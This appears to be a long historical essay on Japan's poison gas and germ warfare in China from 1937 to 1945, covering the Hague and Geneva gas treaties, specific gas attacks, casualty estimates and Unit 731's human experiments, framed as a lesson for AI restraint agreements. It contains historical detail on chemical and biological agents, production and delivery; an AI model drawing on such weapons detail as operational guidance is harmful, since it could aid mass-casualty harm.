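# Japanese chemical and biological warfare in China, and what it means for AI restraint agreements

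## Gas, germ weapons and the law before 1937

Between 1937 and 1945 the Japanese army used poison gas throughout its war in China and spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. It used almost no gas or germ weapons against American and British forces, who had their own gas and threatened to retaliate with it. An ABC-CLIO reference work describes Japan as careful to avoid such use against these two enemies. After the surrender, the United States protected the germ-warfare scientists from prosecution in return for their data. The Tokyo Trial (the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's wartime leaders from 1946 to 1948) punished nobody for using gas or germ weapons. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* adds that postwar Japan never indicted war crimes suspects on its own initiative.

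Selective violation means breaking a rule of restraint only against parties who cannot punish the breach. It is a danger for any agreement between states that limits how AI systems are developed or used, since the parties would differ greatly in strength. In the Japanese case, the problem began with the law, which by 1937 prohibited much but left most of the enforcement to the victim.

### The Hague rules

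Governments agreed to limit gas weapons before any army had used them on a modern battlefield. At The Hague in July 1899, they signed a declaration that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The signatories agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, and it ceased to apply once a state that had not accepted it joined either side.

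The 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases covered only projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915 the German army instead opened some 5,700 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French and British trenches. The Hague Regulations on land warfare, of 1899 and 1907, were broader in principle. Article 23(a) forbade poison and Article 23(e) forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, a note in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, treats the gas declaration as one application of those older customary rules. Governments never settled whether "poison" included a gas cloud released against soldiers.

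Japan ratified the 1899 declaration on 6 October 1900 and China on 21 November 1904, according to Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty register. The United States is not on the list. Japan and China fought from July 1937 without declaring war, and Japan called the fighting an "incident". When China declared war in December 1941, the lapsing clause applied because the United States had just entered on its side. On a very literal reading, the one gas treaty that both states had ratified therefore never operated between them. That reading is a bad one, because two armies fighting over half a country are at war whatever their governments call it, but a government could still have used it as an argument.

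### The Geneva Protocol

Gas caused between 500,000 and 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, and the victors then tried to ban it properly. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the attempt through League of Nations records. It took two conferences, and the arguments at both explain why the resulting protocol banned the use of gas but not its possession.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a sub-committee on chemical warfare reported that no one could prohibit or supervise research on new gases, and that restricting manufacture was impossible because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. It thought the only practical limit was to forbid the use of gas against cities and other large bodies of non-combatants. The American delegation rejected that conclusion and secured a treaty article banning any use of gas in war. Japan accepted the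 article, but the treaty never came into force because France objected to its submarine clauses and refused to ratify it.

The United States tried again in May 1925, at a League conference in Geneva on the arms trade, this time proposing to ban the export of poison gas. Delegates from countries without a chemical industry objected. General de Marinis of Italy argued that, unless states first gave up using gas, an export ban would give the gas-producing powers a disproportionate advantage. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil added that a powerful state outside the agreement would leave even the producers who kept to it at a dangerous disadvantage. The conference dropped the export ban and wrote a separate protocol based on the Washington wording. Poland's General Sosnkowski insisted on including germ warfare, arguing that bacteriological weapons were easier and cheaper to make than gas and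 could be made in complete secrecy.

Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925. In the ICRC's text, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), the parties accept the ban on using such gases in war, along with "all analogous liquids materials or devices", and extend it to bacteriological methods of warfare. The Protocol does not stop states from researching, manufacturing, testing or stockpiling either weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that it had no provisions for verification, as it was a rule of warfare and not an arms control agreement. The Protocol created no inspectors, set no penalties and gave no body the task of judging complaints.

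In the Protocol's most important phrase, the parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this as making the Protocol a contract, so that if one side breaks it by using gas, the other may reply with gas. He also concludes that it protects only the parties, so a party at war with a non-party, a colony or an insurgent group has no obligations to that enemy under it. Many governments wrote both points into formal reservations when they joined. The list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) marks seventeen states that had joined with such reservations by July 1937, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union. Nearly all of the seventeen declared that the ban would cease to hold towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it.

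In practice, therefore, the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first. It was enforced by the threat of retaliation in kind, meaning with the same class of weapon, which required the stockpiles that the Protocol allowed. Two states with gas could hold each other to the promise, but a state without gas could only appeal to the text and try to stir up outrage abroad.

### Who was bound in 1937

Some states were party to both gas agreements, and others to only one. The dates below come from the American list and the Dutch register, specifically its page on the 1899 declaration and Overheid.nl's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*.

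| State | 1899 gas declaration | Geneva Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| China | 21 November 1904 | August 1929 |
| Japan | 6 October 1900 | 21 May 1970 |
| United States | not a party | 10 April 1975 |
| United Kingdom | 30 August 1907 | 9 April 1930 |
| Italy | 4 September 1900 | 3 April 1928 |
| Ethiopia | 9 August 1935 | September–October 1935 |

FAS dates China's accession to the Geneva Protocol to 7 August 1929, and Overheid.nl dates it to 24 August. The Protocol's terms probably explain the gap, since an accession took effect only when the French government notified the other powers. One list seems to record the deposit in Paris and the other the notification. The same explanation fits Ethiopia, which has 18 September 1935 in one list and 7 October in the other. Overheid.nl also lists a 1925 signature for China and a 1975 signature for the United States. Both look like clerical errors, since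 China acceded, as states do when they have not signed, and the American delegation signed with the others in 1925. The Senate then declined to ratify the Protocol for half a century, after the army and the American Chemical Society had lobbied against it.

China joined without reservation. Japan signed the Protocol on the first day but did not ratify it until forty-five years later. The Protocol binds a signatory only from the day it deposits its ratification, and only towards others that have done the same, so in 1937 neither country had any obligation to the other under it.

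It is hard to say what duty Japan took on by signing the Geneva Protocol without ratifying it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies, but that convention dates from 1969 and does not apply retroactively. Before the war, lawyers could argue that good faith imposed a similar duty, but it was a limited one, and they usually understood it to forbid acts that would make later compliance impossible. Japan's use of gas in 1938 did not make it impossible to comply with the Protocol after ratifying it in 1970.

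Japan's use of gas is harder to defend morally, because Japan had earlier supported banning it. It accepted the gas article at Washington in 1922, and at Geneva in June 1925 its delegate preferred a Swiss draft that would have condemned gas immediately to one that left the matter to a later conference. Even so, the Geneva conference's legal committee could not agree that existing international law already forbade gas, so a government could cite the minutes to argue that the question was open. Japanese officers later made a narrower claim, that the ban did not cover sneezing and vomiting gases.

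### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

The Protocol's first serious test came in a war between two of its parties. Italy had ratified it in 1928 without reservation. Ethiopia hurried to join both gas agreements in the weeks before Italy invaded on 3 October 1935, and according to the Dutch register, its accession to the Protocol took effect four days after the war began.

From December 1935 Italian forces used mustard gas and other agents, much of it from the air, against Ethiopian soldiers and civilians who had no protection. Red Cross physicians treated and documented the casualties. Emperor Haile Selassie protested to the League, and in June 1936, after his army had collapsed, he addressed its Assembly in person. Unlike Japan's later use of gas, Italy's raised no legal doubt, because Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol and Italy had used gas first.

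The League had imposed economic sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but they left out oil, which an army with aircraft and lorries needed most. Members never added a penalty for the gas attacks. Ethiopia fell in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that July.

Doglia (2018), in *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal*, suggests that the League's feeble condemnation of Italy possibly influenced Japan's regular use of lethal agents in China from late 1938. The order of events fits, but it would fit equally well if Japanese commanders had considered only China's weakness and not Ethiopia. It is safer to say that by 1937 any general staff could see that Italy had faced very few consequences for waging a gas war against an unarmed opponent.

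### Japan's gas and germ programmes

Japan came late to chemical warfare. Koizumi Chikahiko, a surgeon at the Army Medical College who had studied asphyxiating gas since 1911, urged the army to build a chemical arsenal after hearing of the gas attack at Ypres. By 1917 he had a laboratory. Fear of gas attacks on the Japanese expedition in Siberia strengthened his case, and in 1919, after the military attaché Hisamura Taneki returned from inspecting chemical weapon factories abroad, the army created its Institute for Scientific Research to develop gas and protection against it. Doglia reports that a German pupil of Fritz Haber, the chemist behind the Ypres attack, taught Japanese army and navy scientists between 1925 and 1927. The army had tested mustard gas in Japan by the year the country signed the Geneva Protocol.

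In 1927 the army chose Okunoshima, a small island off the coast of Hiroshima prefecture, as the site for a factory to mass-produce poison gas. The island offered enough secrecy, had its own running water and was fifteen minutes by boat from the mainland. A minister with family ties to the nearest town had also recommended it to the army minister. The plant opened in May 1929. It made some civilian products, such as a cyanide insecticide from 1930, but its purpose was military. It began with four kinds of gas and added lewisite and a vomiting agent in 1933. The army gave its agents colour names, including Red for the sneezing and vomiting gases and Yellow for the blister agents, mustard gas and lewisite. Yearly output of mustard gas rose from 15 tons in 1936 to 125 tons in 1937.

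A gas school opened at Narashino, near Tokyo, in 1933 and trained 225 men in its first year. Army instructors used a 1936 textbook to teach recruits that gas was a humane weapon because it disabled men without killing them. Yet Japan's total wartime gas production was a fifth of Britain's, a tenth of Germany's and a twentieth of America's.

Japan had used gas before 1937 in Taiwan, then its colony, where no treaty prohibited it. When the indigenous Seediq people rose in the Wushe rebellion of 1930, the garrison, according to Doglia, bombed them with prussic acid, phosgene and mustard gas without approval from Tokyo. In 1932 the army ministry authorised the use of riot-control agents in Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan had set up in Manchuria.

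The germ programme grew out of the same medical college. In 1932 Koizumi put a younger army doctor, Ishii Shiro, in charge of what became Unit 731, the army's main germ-warfare unit. Disease had long worried Japanese army doctors because it caused ten times as many casualties as the enemy did in the 1894–95 war with China. Preventing epidemics was a real task for the unit, and also a cover for its other task, turning plague, cholera, anthrax and similar diseases into weapons. Ishii did the weapons work near Harbin in Manchuria, far from Japanese universities and newspapers, where his staff could experiment on prisoners, whom they killed in the process. In 1936 the army made the group a permanent unit of the Kwantung Army, its force in Manchuria, and called it an epidemic prevention department. Work on a large compound at Pingfan, outside Harbin, followed.

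The Western bacteriologists whom the League consulted in 1923–24 doubted that germs could survive the firing of a shell or that an army could keep an epidemic away from its own side. The only delivery method they thought dangerous was dropping germ-filled glass globes from aeroplanes. Ishii's unit later came to rely on aircraft as well.

### China without gas

China had no comparable industry and no significant stock of gas, and Doglia states that it lacked the technical ability to retaliate in kind. Its soldiers had few masks and little gas training, and its civilians had neither. Japan's own protection was patchy. Towards the end of the war it had about 900,000 masks for 2.25 million men, and many of those masks were defective. But Japan had been making masks since 1927 and could choose when and where to release gas.

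The League's experts warned in their 1924 report, well before the fighting began, that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could do secret research, convert its ordinary factories to making poison and gain an immense superiority over an unprepared population. They also judged that no one had yet solved the problem of protecting civilians. Governments at the League asked for these findings to be widely publicised, but according to Zanders the League never officially released the report.

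## Japan's use of poison gas in China, 1937–1945

Japan had the kind of chemical industry that the League's experts had worried about, though it was small by European standards. Its army began using gas in China within weeks of the first clash near Beijing in July 1937. Grunden (2017), in *No Retaliation in Kind*, compared recorded gas attacks with what senior officers told American interrogators after the surrender. He concluded that Japanese policy permitted gas in China, where the enemy could not retaliate with gas.

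Historians have had to piece that policy together from incomplete records. American air raids burned many of the army's records, and on 15 August 1945 the Japanese government ordered the destruction of most of the rest. The surviving records include papers captured by Chinese and American forces, some microfilm, files in foreign archives and a battle report that a soldier may have kept for himself. The officers who could have filled the gaps expected to stand trial. The Office of the Chief Chemical Officer's *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946), written at the American headquarters in Tokyo, warned that witnesses were reluctant to talk about policy, intentions and the actual use of gas.

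### First trials and approvals, 1937–1938

At the start of the war, the army ministry forbade lethal gas because it feared the reaction abroad. According to Doglia, the agents that came into wide use in 1937 were non-lethal. The historians Awaya Kentaro and Yoshimi Yoshiaki found Kwantung Army papers that date the first use of gas to the days after the July clash. According to Wakabayashi's summary of their work in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, the army wanted to test its gas and gain experience for a war it expected to fight against the Soviet Union. Many field commanders objected because they thought using gas was demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it.

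In October 1937 the army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well the Chinese had prepared for gas. By the following spring Chinese resistance had become so stubborn that the commanders dropped their objections. In May 1938 Japanese troops used tear gas and Red agents in the battle for Xuzhou, a major railway junction, and they used both again that year in the advance on Wuhan, the Yangtze city called Hankow in wartime reports.

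Field Marshal Hata Shunroku, who commanded in central China, told the Americans that he had asked Imperial General Headquarters in Tokyo for permission to use tear and sneezing gas, and that it had agreed. He and Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, both said that the policy lasted until at least late 1944. The use of Red agents was therefore authorized by the high command rather than improvised locally.

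In June 1938 Chinese troops took two secret papers from the bodies of Japanese officers near Anqing, a port on the Yangtze. One assigned a squad of gas troops to the right flank of the attack and a company to the left. The other, marked to be burned after use, was a plan to use gas during the landing and the assault, and to use leftover "green gas" for mopping up inside the city. The Chinese government told the Americans that green gas meant chlorine. That was probably a mistake, because green meant tear gas in the Japanese colour code, according to Doglia. Colonel Joseph Stilwell, the American military attaché, also doubted that the gas was chlorine, although he was satisfied that the Japanese had often used tear and sneezing gas. The papers show how routine gas had become, but they are poor evidence that the gas at Anqing was lethal.

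The evidence from Matang, further up the river, is more serious. After fighting there in early July 1938, a British doctor, H. Talbot, examined nineteen Chinese soldiers in hospitals at Nanchang. Six were very seriously ill, and he expected five of them to die. Four other men had died before he could see them. One soldier had lost both eyes, two had lost one eye each, and eight had skin ulcers. Talbot had found only one case of eye trouble among the four to five thousand other wounded soldiers he had seen.

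He diagnosed poisoning by a mustard-type gas. M. E. Barker of the US Chemical Warfare Service read the report in Washington and thought the blindness pointed to lewisite. Barker believed the Japanese were running a small field test "using the Chinese for test animals".

Both diagnoses imply that Yellow agents were used ten months before the directive that ordered their use. Hata denied that his troops had used any such gas, as did every other officer the Americans questioned. Talbot had no chemical analysis and saw the men about a week after the fighting, but he is a better witness than Hata, a field marshal whom the Allies put on trial in the spring of 1946.

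Some early allegations were weaker. In the autumn of 1937 an American officer took two naval doctors to a hospital in Nanjing, where Chinese doctors and the hospital's Austrian head had certified three or four soldiers from the Shanghai front as mustard gas casualties. Ten days had passed since the supposed attack, and the British naval doctor said the soldiers might have had scabies.

### Yellow agents, 1939–1940

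In Army Directive 452, dated 13 May 1939, Imperial Headquarters ordered field units to "employ special material yellow" and to study its value in campaigns in occupied territory. Yellow agents burn the skin, eyes and lungs and can kill. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported the directive in August 1994, after it turned up among microfilmed army papers.

Wakabayashi calls the directive conclusive proof that the high command ordered the use of lethal gas and did not merely send it to the front. He adds that the Tokyo military archive that holds the papers could not locate the original directive. Two years before the *Asahi* report, in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, he had said only that the emperor issued orders to deploy gas, "if not actually use" it.

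Two months after the directive, a gas battalion fired Yellow shells in Shanxi, a mountainous northern province. The historian Matsuno Seiya found the battalion's own report, which is about a hundred pages long and includes shelling records and copies of orders. The Japan Times (2019) described its contents. On 6 July 1939 the battalion fired 31 Red shells at a machine-gun position. On 17 July it fired 60 Red and 28 Yellow shells to support infantry, and the next day it fired 140 Red and 20 Yellow. Its officers thought Red shells were necessary to dislodge Chinese troops from a secure position in the mountains, and they rated the Yellow shells "extremely effective".

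Matsuno considers this the first confirmed record of Japanese ground forces using a blister agent in China. He also thinks the army chose a remote place because its use of gas was less likely to be discovered there. This is a guess about motive, and the army may have chosen the mountains because the Chinese had dug in there.

Doglia dates the regular use of lethal agents from December 1938 to July 1940, starting five months before Directive 452. Taken with Matang, this means that either units were trying out lethal gas before Tokyo ordered them to, or Tokyo had given earlier permissions whose papers have not been found. Historians have only scattered documents, so the earliest known order is a poor guide to when Tokyo first gave permission.

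The trials continued after 1940. On 24 July 1941 Japanese artillery shelled a Chinese position in Fujian, on the south-east coast. An American missionary, Charles Winter, saw nineteen of the soldiers in hospital a few days later, some with raw burns as large as a square foot. The doctor in charge thought the cause was probably mustard vapour. The soldiers said the Japanese had not tried to occupy the position, which would be expected if the attack was a test of the gas.

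### The emperor's part

The American investigators of 1946 concluded that the chief of the Army General Staff authorized the use of gas in China, "probably" without the emperor's prior agreement, because the army regarded it as its own operational matter. They thought the government of the day and its successors had at least condoned the policy, since China had complained to the League of Nations in May 1938 and ministers could hardly have missed it. Most of the officers questioned said that using gas against the Western powers would have required the emperor's personal decision.

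Later historians give Emperor Hirohito a larger part. Herbert Bix's biography *Hirohito and the Making of Modern Japan* (2000), excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare*, describes how the emperor always read the army orders of Imperial Headquarters, and the chief of staff then issued more detailed directives based on them. On 15 May 1939 Hirohito sealed Army Order 301, which authorised field studies of chemical warfare along the border between Manchukuo and the Soviet Union. In July 1940 he approved a request from Prince Kan'in, then chief of the Army General Staff, to let the commander of the Southern China Area Army use poison gas. A year later Kan'in's successor forbade the troops entering southern Indochina, where Western powers had interests, to use gas.

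The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. It is most direct for the approval of July 1940, which concerned the use of gas against Chinese forces and which Bix attributes to Hirohito personally. Order 301 is weaker evidence than it looks because it concerned a different frontier and Bix calls the content of the studies unclear. It is also dated two days after Directive 452, so the directive cannot have been based on it. For Directive 452, Wakabayashi relies on the general agreement of Japanese historians that the high command normally issued such directives with the emperor's knowledge and approval. This argument is sound, but it rests on routine practice, not a sealed document. For the Red agents of 1938, the only direct testimony comes from the officers.

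Their word carries little weight here because they had reasons to protect the emperor, and the headquarters that published the report had advised Washington in January 1946 against trying him. Doglia regards it as certain that the army used chemical weapons with Hirohito's approval, and notes that Koizumi Chikahiko, the surgeon who had founded the gas programme, lectured the emperor on protection against gas as early as 1929. Officials of the army's gas school told the Americans that offensive training ended in 1942 because the emperor feared that troops would use gas without authority. If he feared this, he knew that his troops had gas and might use it. It is reasonable to conclude that he knew of the gas war in general and approved at least part of it, though the date of his first approval is unknown.

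### Yichang, October 1941

In October 1941, the Japanese garrison at Yichang, a port on the middle Yangtze, held the city behind a belt of strongpoints in the surrounding hills. Chinese troops attacked uphill and finally broke through. The Japanese then fired gas shells at them from the rear and flanks.

The first Chinese announcements were vague, and both the American attaché and the Russians in Chongqing, the wartime capital, doubted them. Japan denied the claims. Opinion changed when Jack Belden, an American correspondent, returned from the front. He had not seen the attack, but he had seen the casualties and talked to Red Cross doctors and soldiers who had fought there. In 1941, TIME treated his account as the first confirmation, after many false reports, that any belligerent in the world war had used gas.

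On 28 October a Chinese military spokesman reported 340 gas shells and about 1,350 casualties, of whom 750 died. The next day's message listed 300 aerial bombs and more than 1,000 shells. The US Chemical Warfare Service thought the larger figures were closer to the truth, given the number of casualties and the size of the gassed area. The spokesman had named tear, sneezing and mustard gas. The American chemists thought that lewisite alone could have produced every symptom, but they did not rule out a mixture with mustard gas, because unexploded Japanese bombs containing both had recently turned up.

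About 56 per cent of the reported casualties at Yichang died, compared with roughly 13 per cent in the best-known estimate for Chinese regular troops over the whole war. Troops with little protection, caught in the open by a blister agent, could plausibly have died at that rate, but the spokesman may also have counted men killed by bullets and shell fragments in the same hours.

According to Wakabayashi, Awaya and Yoshimi concluded from Japanese army documents that only the last-minute use of gas averted a disastrous defeat at Yichang. Belden, writing from the Chinese side, likewise described gas as a last resort after the breakthrough. Nobody can show that the Japanese garrison would have fallen without it, but the sequence of events is well supported. Yichang is also the clearest case of how much gas could help an army whose enemy had none. If the Chinese artillery had had gas shells, the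 besieged garrison, confined to fixed positions, would have been a very easy target for retaliation.

### Beitan, May 1942

In north China the Japanese army was also fighting Communist guerrillas, who lived among the villagers and depended on them. The army responded with what the Chinese called the Three-All campaigns (burn all, kill all, loot all). Many villages on the Hebei plain had dug tunnels where people could hide or fight.

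On 27 May 1942 Japanese troops surrounded Beitan, in Hebei, to wipe out the resistance forces based there and their supporters. Many villagers took refuge in tunnels, and the soldiers gassed them. Li Qingxiang, then fifteen, lost two brothers and two sisters in the attack. The Japan Times (1998), which spelled the village's name Beitong, interviewed him when he came to Japan with four other villagers to ask for reparations. Japanese researchers identified the gas as a sneezing agent, which would make it Red. Chinese accounts put civilian casualties at more than 800.

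The date and region in Li's account match separate evidence of the same campaign. In 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi* obtained Foreign Ministry documents about a Chinese trial of an officer who had ordered the use of gas in northern China in May 1942. The web history *Poison Gas in World War II* summarizes that story without naming a village, so the summary supports the general picture but not Li's account in particular.

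Li's testimony does not establish how each of his relatives died, since soldiers also killed people above ground in such operations. But a sneezing gas that people might survive in the open air is more dangerous in a closed tunnel, where nobody can get away from it and some of the people inside are children.

### How many attacks, and how many casualties

In 1946 the Nationalist government produced the first full count of Japanese gas attacks. It listed 1,312 attacks and 36,968 casualties, almost all from battles fought by the regular army, so it largely left out the war against the guerrillas. Chi Hsueh-jen, a researcher with the Chinese army's anti-chemical warfare division, revised the count in a 582-page history that the army published for internal use in 1991. He added evidence from Chinese army telegrams and from statements by named Japanese prisoners.

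*Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* introduced Chi's results to English readers, relying largely on Japanese newspaper reports about the book. The averages below were calculated by division.

| Count | Attacks | Casualties | Casualties per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist government, 1946 | 1,312 | 36,968 | 28.2 |
| Chi, attacks on regular troops | 1,668 | 47,000 | 28.2 |
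| Chi, attacks on guerrillas and villagers | 423 | 33,000 | 78.0 |
| Chi, all attacks | 2,091 | about 80,000 | 38.3 |

The Nationalist average and Chi's average for regular troops are both 28.18 casualties per attack. Multiplying Chi's 1,668 attacks by the Nationalist average gives 46,999, so probably nobody counted 47,000 casualties. Chi, or someone before him, probably found 356 further attacks and assumed that each had caused as many casualties as the average attack in the older records. The estimate may still be about right, but it gives no independent support to the Nationalist figure. Later references to some two thousand attacks and eighty thousand victims, such as Doglia's, probably go back to Chi, judging by their numbers, and if so they give no independent support either.

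The figure of 33,000 for the guerrilla war is also uncertain, because it is the rounded total of 80,000 minus the 47,000. A total of 75,000 would lower the guerrilla average to 66 casualties per attack, and a total of 85,000 would raise it to 90. Either way, the average attack in the guerrilla war caused at least twice as many casualties as the average attack on regular troops.

Wakabayashi considered this gap perhaps the most important finding in the book, and there are good reasons to expect it. Villagers had no masks, they crowded into tunnels and cellars, and troops on a Three-All campaign did not distinguish them from fighters. Reporting may have widened the gap, because a regular army reports small gas attacks as well as large ones, while villagers remember the attacks that killed their neighbours and may never report those that left them coughing. Beitan alone does not explain the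 gap, since 800 casualties would be about 2 per cent of the 33,000.

In his later *Documents* article, Wakabayashi wrote that Communist troops and civilians made up almost 80 per cent of the victims in Chi's study. In Chi's figures, their share is 41 per cent (33,000 of 80,000). The most likely explanation is that Wakabayashi confused this with the share of attacks directed against regular, mostly Nationalist, troops, which was 79.8 per cent (1,668 of 2,091). Communist areas suffered about a fifth of the attacks and about two fifths of the casualties.

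Chi's book also has a political purpose. He condemned Japan's postwar governments for evading responsibility, and the book appeared while China was pressing Japan to remove the gas shells it had left behind. Awaya still judged the book highly reliable and found that it agreed with Japanese army sources on many points. Its total is the best available, but it is an estimate with a wide margin of error.

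### Why most of the gas was not the lethal kind

Chi could identify the type of gas in 671 attacks. Japan used mustard or another lethal gas in 125 of them (19 per cent). He counted about 6,000 dead and 41,000 wounded among the regular troops, a low death rate given the weapon's reputation.

This was partly a matter of policy, since Tokyo had approved Red agents for major campaigns by 1938, while Directive 452 treated Yellow agents as something to study. Lethal gas could also harm the troops who released it if the wind changed. The tactical reason, according to Awaya, is that Japanese units often used gas to disable the enemy briefly before killing them with bayonet, sword or bullet, which was cheap and often left no sign that gas had been used.

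If Awaya is right, the ratio of dead to wounded understates the effect of gas, because a soldier who was choking on gas when he was bayoneted would probably not be counted among the gas dead. The share of attacks attributed to lethal gas, however, may be too high. Mustard burns last for weeks and a doctor can recognise them, whereas the effects of a sneezing gas usually pass. Doglia notes that the use of vomiting and tear agents is difficult to prove. Red and tear gas therefore probably made up a larger share of the 1,420 attacks that Chi could not classify than of the 671 that he could.

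### The dispute over Red agents

Every Japanese army officer the Americans questioned in 1945–46 insisted that Red agents and tear gas were not poison gases under international law, because neither caused death or permanent injury. Fukuda Masaki, a graduate of the wartime gas school who was second in command of the Self-Defense Forces' chemical school in 1985, later made a similar argument. He said that Red was not strictly a toxic gas, that no law had banned it, and that the army had used it only to disable people temporarily, as Western police use gas against riots.

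The army's own literature contradicts the factual half of this defence. In April 1939 the Inspectorate General of Military Education, which oversaw army training, printed a top-secret volume of lessons from the fighting in China. One chapter describes Chinese soldiers dying of asphyxiation from "special toxic smoke", the army's term for both Red and tear agents. American forces later captured a copy, and the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer published a translation as an appendix to its report, alongside the officers' denials. The army's training staff therefore knew of these deaths by the spring of 1939, when Tokyo ordered trials of Yellow agents.

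The officers are no more credible in general. They also denied using mustard gas or lewisite, but Directive 452 and the Shanxi battle report both show that the army did. According to Chi's book, two well-known Communist commanders, Wang Zhen and He Long, suffered lasting harm from Japanese gas, though this is evidence of harm from Red agents only if Red was the gas that injured them.

The legal half of the argument is harder to dismiss, because Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. In *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, Wakabayashi replies that laws and treaties Japan had pledged to uphold forbade Red agents, which is too hasty if he means the Protocol. Had Japan been a party, the officers' distinction would have helped them little, since the Protocol covers "other gases" as well as poisonous ones. The 1899 declaration on gas projectiles supports a stronger case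 because it covered harmful gases as well as asphyxiating ones. It therefore applied to a Red shell whose only purpose was to spread gas, whether or not the shell usually killed. The Shanxi battalion fired 231 of these shells in three days in July 1939, more than two years before anyone could have argued that the declaration had lapsed. A canister that troops lit on the ground was not a projectile, so the case against canisters would have had to rest on the general ban on poison in the Hague Regulations.

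Fukuda's comparison with riot police also leaves out what happened after the gas was used. Police use tear gas to disperse a crowd, and the people in it go home. In China, Japanese troops often used gas before an infantry assault, then attacked men who could no longer see or fight. A gas can raise the number of dead in a battle even if it is not deadly in itself. This is a good reason for a treaty to ban it in war while allowing police to use it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does.

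### Experiments on prisoners

The army also tested gas on prisoners and on its own soldiers. Doglia describes joint tests that the gas school at Narashino coordinated with the Kwantung Army's chemical section, the Army Medical College and the chemical section of the army in China. The testers began with animals and went on to Chinese and Russian prisoners. From 1934 they exposed Japanese soldiers to mustard gas, with different levels of protection, and some of those soldiers died.

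Chi documented 39 cases of experiments on Chinese prisoners, both soldiers and civilians, and put the deaths at about 3,000. That is an average of about 77 deaths per case, so a "case" must often have meant a series of tests. The total calls for some caution because 3,000 is also a common estimate of everyone killed at Unit 731's compound, and the two estimates may overlap.

Japan may also have tested poison on prisoners of war, including Americans. The historian Yuki Tanaka made this allegation in October 1988, according to the Associated Press' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*. If he was right, Japan's restraint towards American forces in battle did not protect the Americans it had already captured. Prisoners could not retaliate, and because the tests were secret, their governments were unlikely to learn of them in time to retaliate on their behalf.

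## Germ attacks on Chinese cities, 1940–1942

Ordinary Japanese soldiers carried gas into battle, and thousands of them saw its effects. A much smaller group of army doctors handled germ weapons, testing diseases on prisoners and then, from 1940, on Chinese towns.

### A department for epidemic prevention

Unit 731's official name was the Kwantung Army Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, dates the unit's first experiments on people to the autumn of 1933, a year after the army's leaders approved Ishii's laboratory in Tokyo. About ten army doctors and a hundred staff carried them out at Beiyinhe, a village about 100 kilometres south of Harbin. All the doctors used false names. They were to find out whether the army could run such experiments in Manchuria and whether the results would be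 useful.

Emperor Hirohito approved the permanent unit of 1936. The war ministry's journal describes his approval as covering one unit to prevent epidemics among humans and another to prevent them among horses. The horse unit, later called Unit 100, also developed germ weapons. The entry contains no hint of this work, so it does not show how much Hirohito knew.

The research staff then changed from army doctors to university scientists. Eight assistant professors and instructors from Kyoto Imperial University arrived in the spring of 1938, and a second group followed within a year. Professors at Tokyo and Kyoto took on contract research in their own laboratories. The army also opened similarly named sister units in Beijing in 1938, in Nanjing and Guangzhou in 1939 and in Singapore in 1942. By the end of 1939 the network employed 10,045 people, almost half of them in Tokyo and at Pingfan,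 the main compound outside Harbin. The historian Matsuno Seiya found a personnel file in Japan's National Archives. According to China Daily's *Document details facts about infamous wartime Japanese unit*, the number of officers managing Unit 731 grew from 70 in 1936 to 455.

In 1940 plague broke out in Changchun, the capital of Manchukuo, and in the nearby town of Nong'an, and the army sent Unit 731 to contain it. A Japanese study, *「シンキョウ・ノウアン ペスト リュウコウ」 (1940ネン) ト 731ブタイ (ジョウ)*, examines what the unit's doctors learned from the sick and the dead, and how this knowledge helped them develop weapons. China Daily's *New evidence of Japanese germ warfare unit made public* reports that in October the Kwantung Army also sent one of its Harbin hospitals for plague "prevention and control".

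Takahashi Masahiko, who ran the unit's plague section, described his research in a 900-page dissertation that Professor Matsumura Takao later found in a storeroom at Keio University's medical library. The South China Morning Post's *Japan tested germ warfare in Jilin, says report* cited the dissertation as evidence that the army had tested germ weapons in the province where both outbreaks occurred. The unit's doctors had an innocent reason to go wherever there was plague, whether or not the unit helped start that epidemic.

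### What the doctors did to prisoners

The doctors infected prisoners, most of them Chinese, with plague, cholera, typhoid, anthrax and other diseases. They watched the illness develop and dissected the prisoners, some while they were still alive. They also froze prisoners' hands and feet to study frostbite. Staff called the prisoners *maruta*, meaning logs. As defeat approached, members of the unit received orders to destroy the evidence and kill the remaining witnesses. A former member named Shimizu told Michigan Public (2025) that he never saw a prisoner alive. His job was to collect their bones after others had killed them and burned the bodies.

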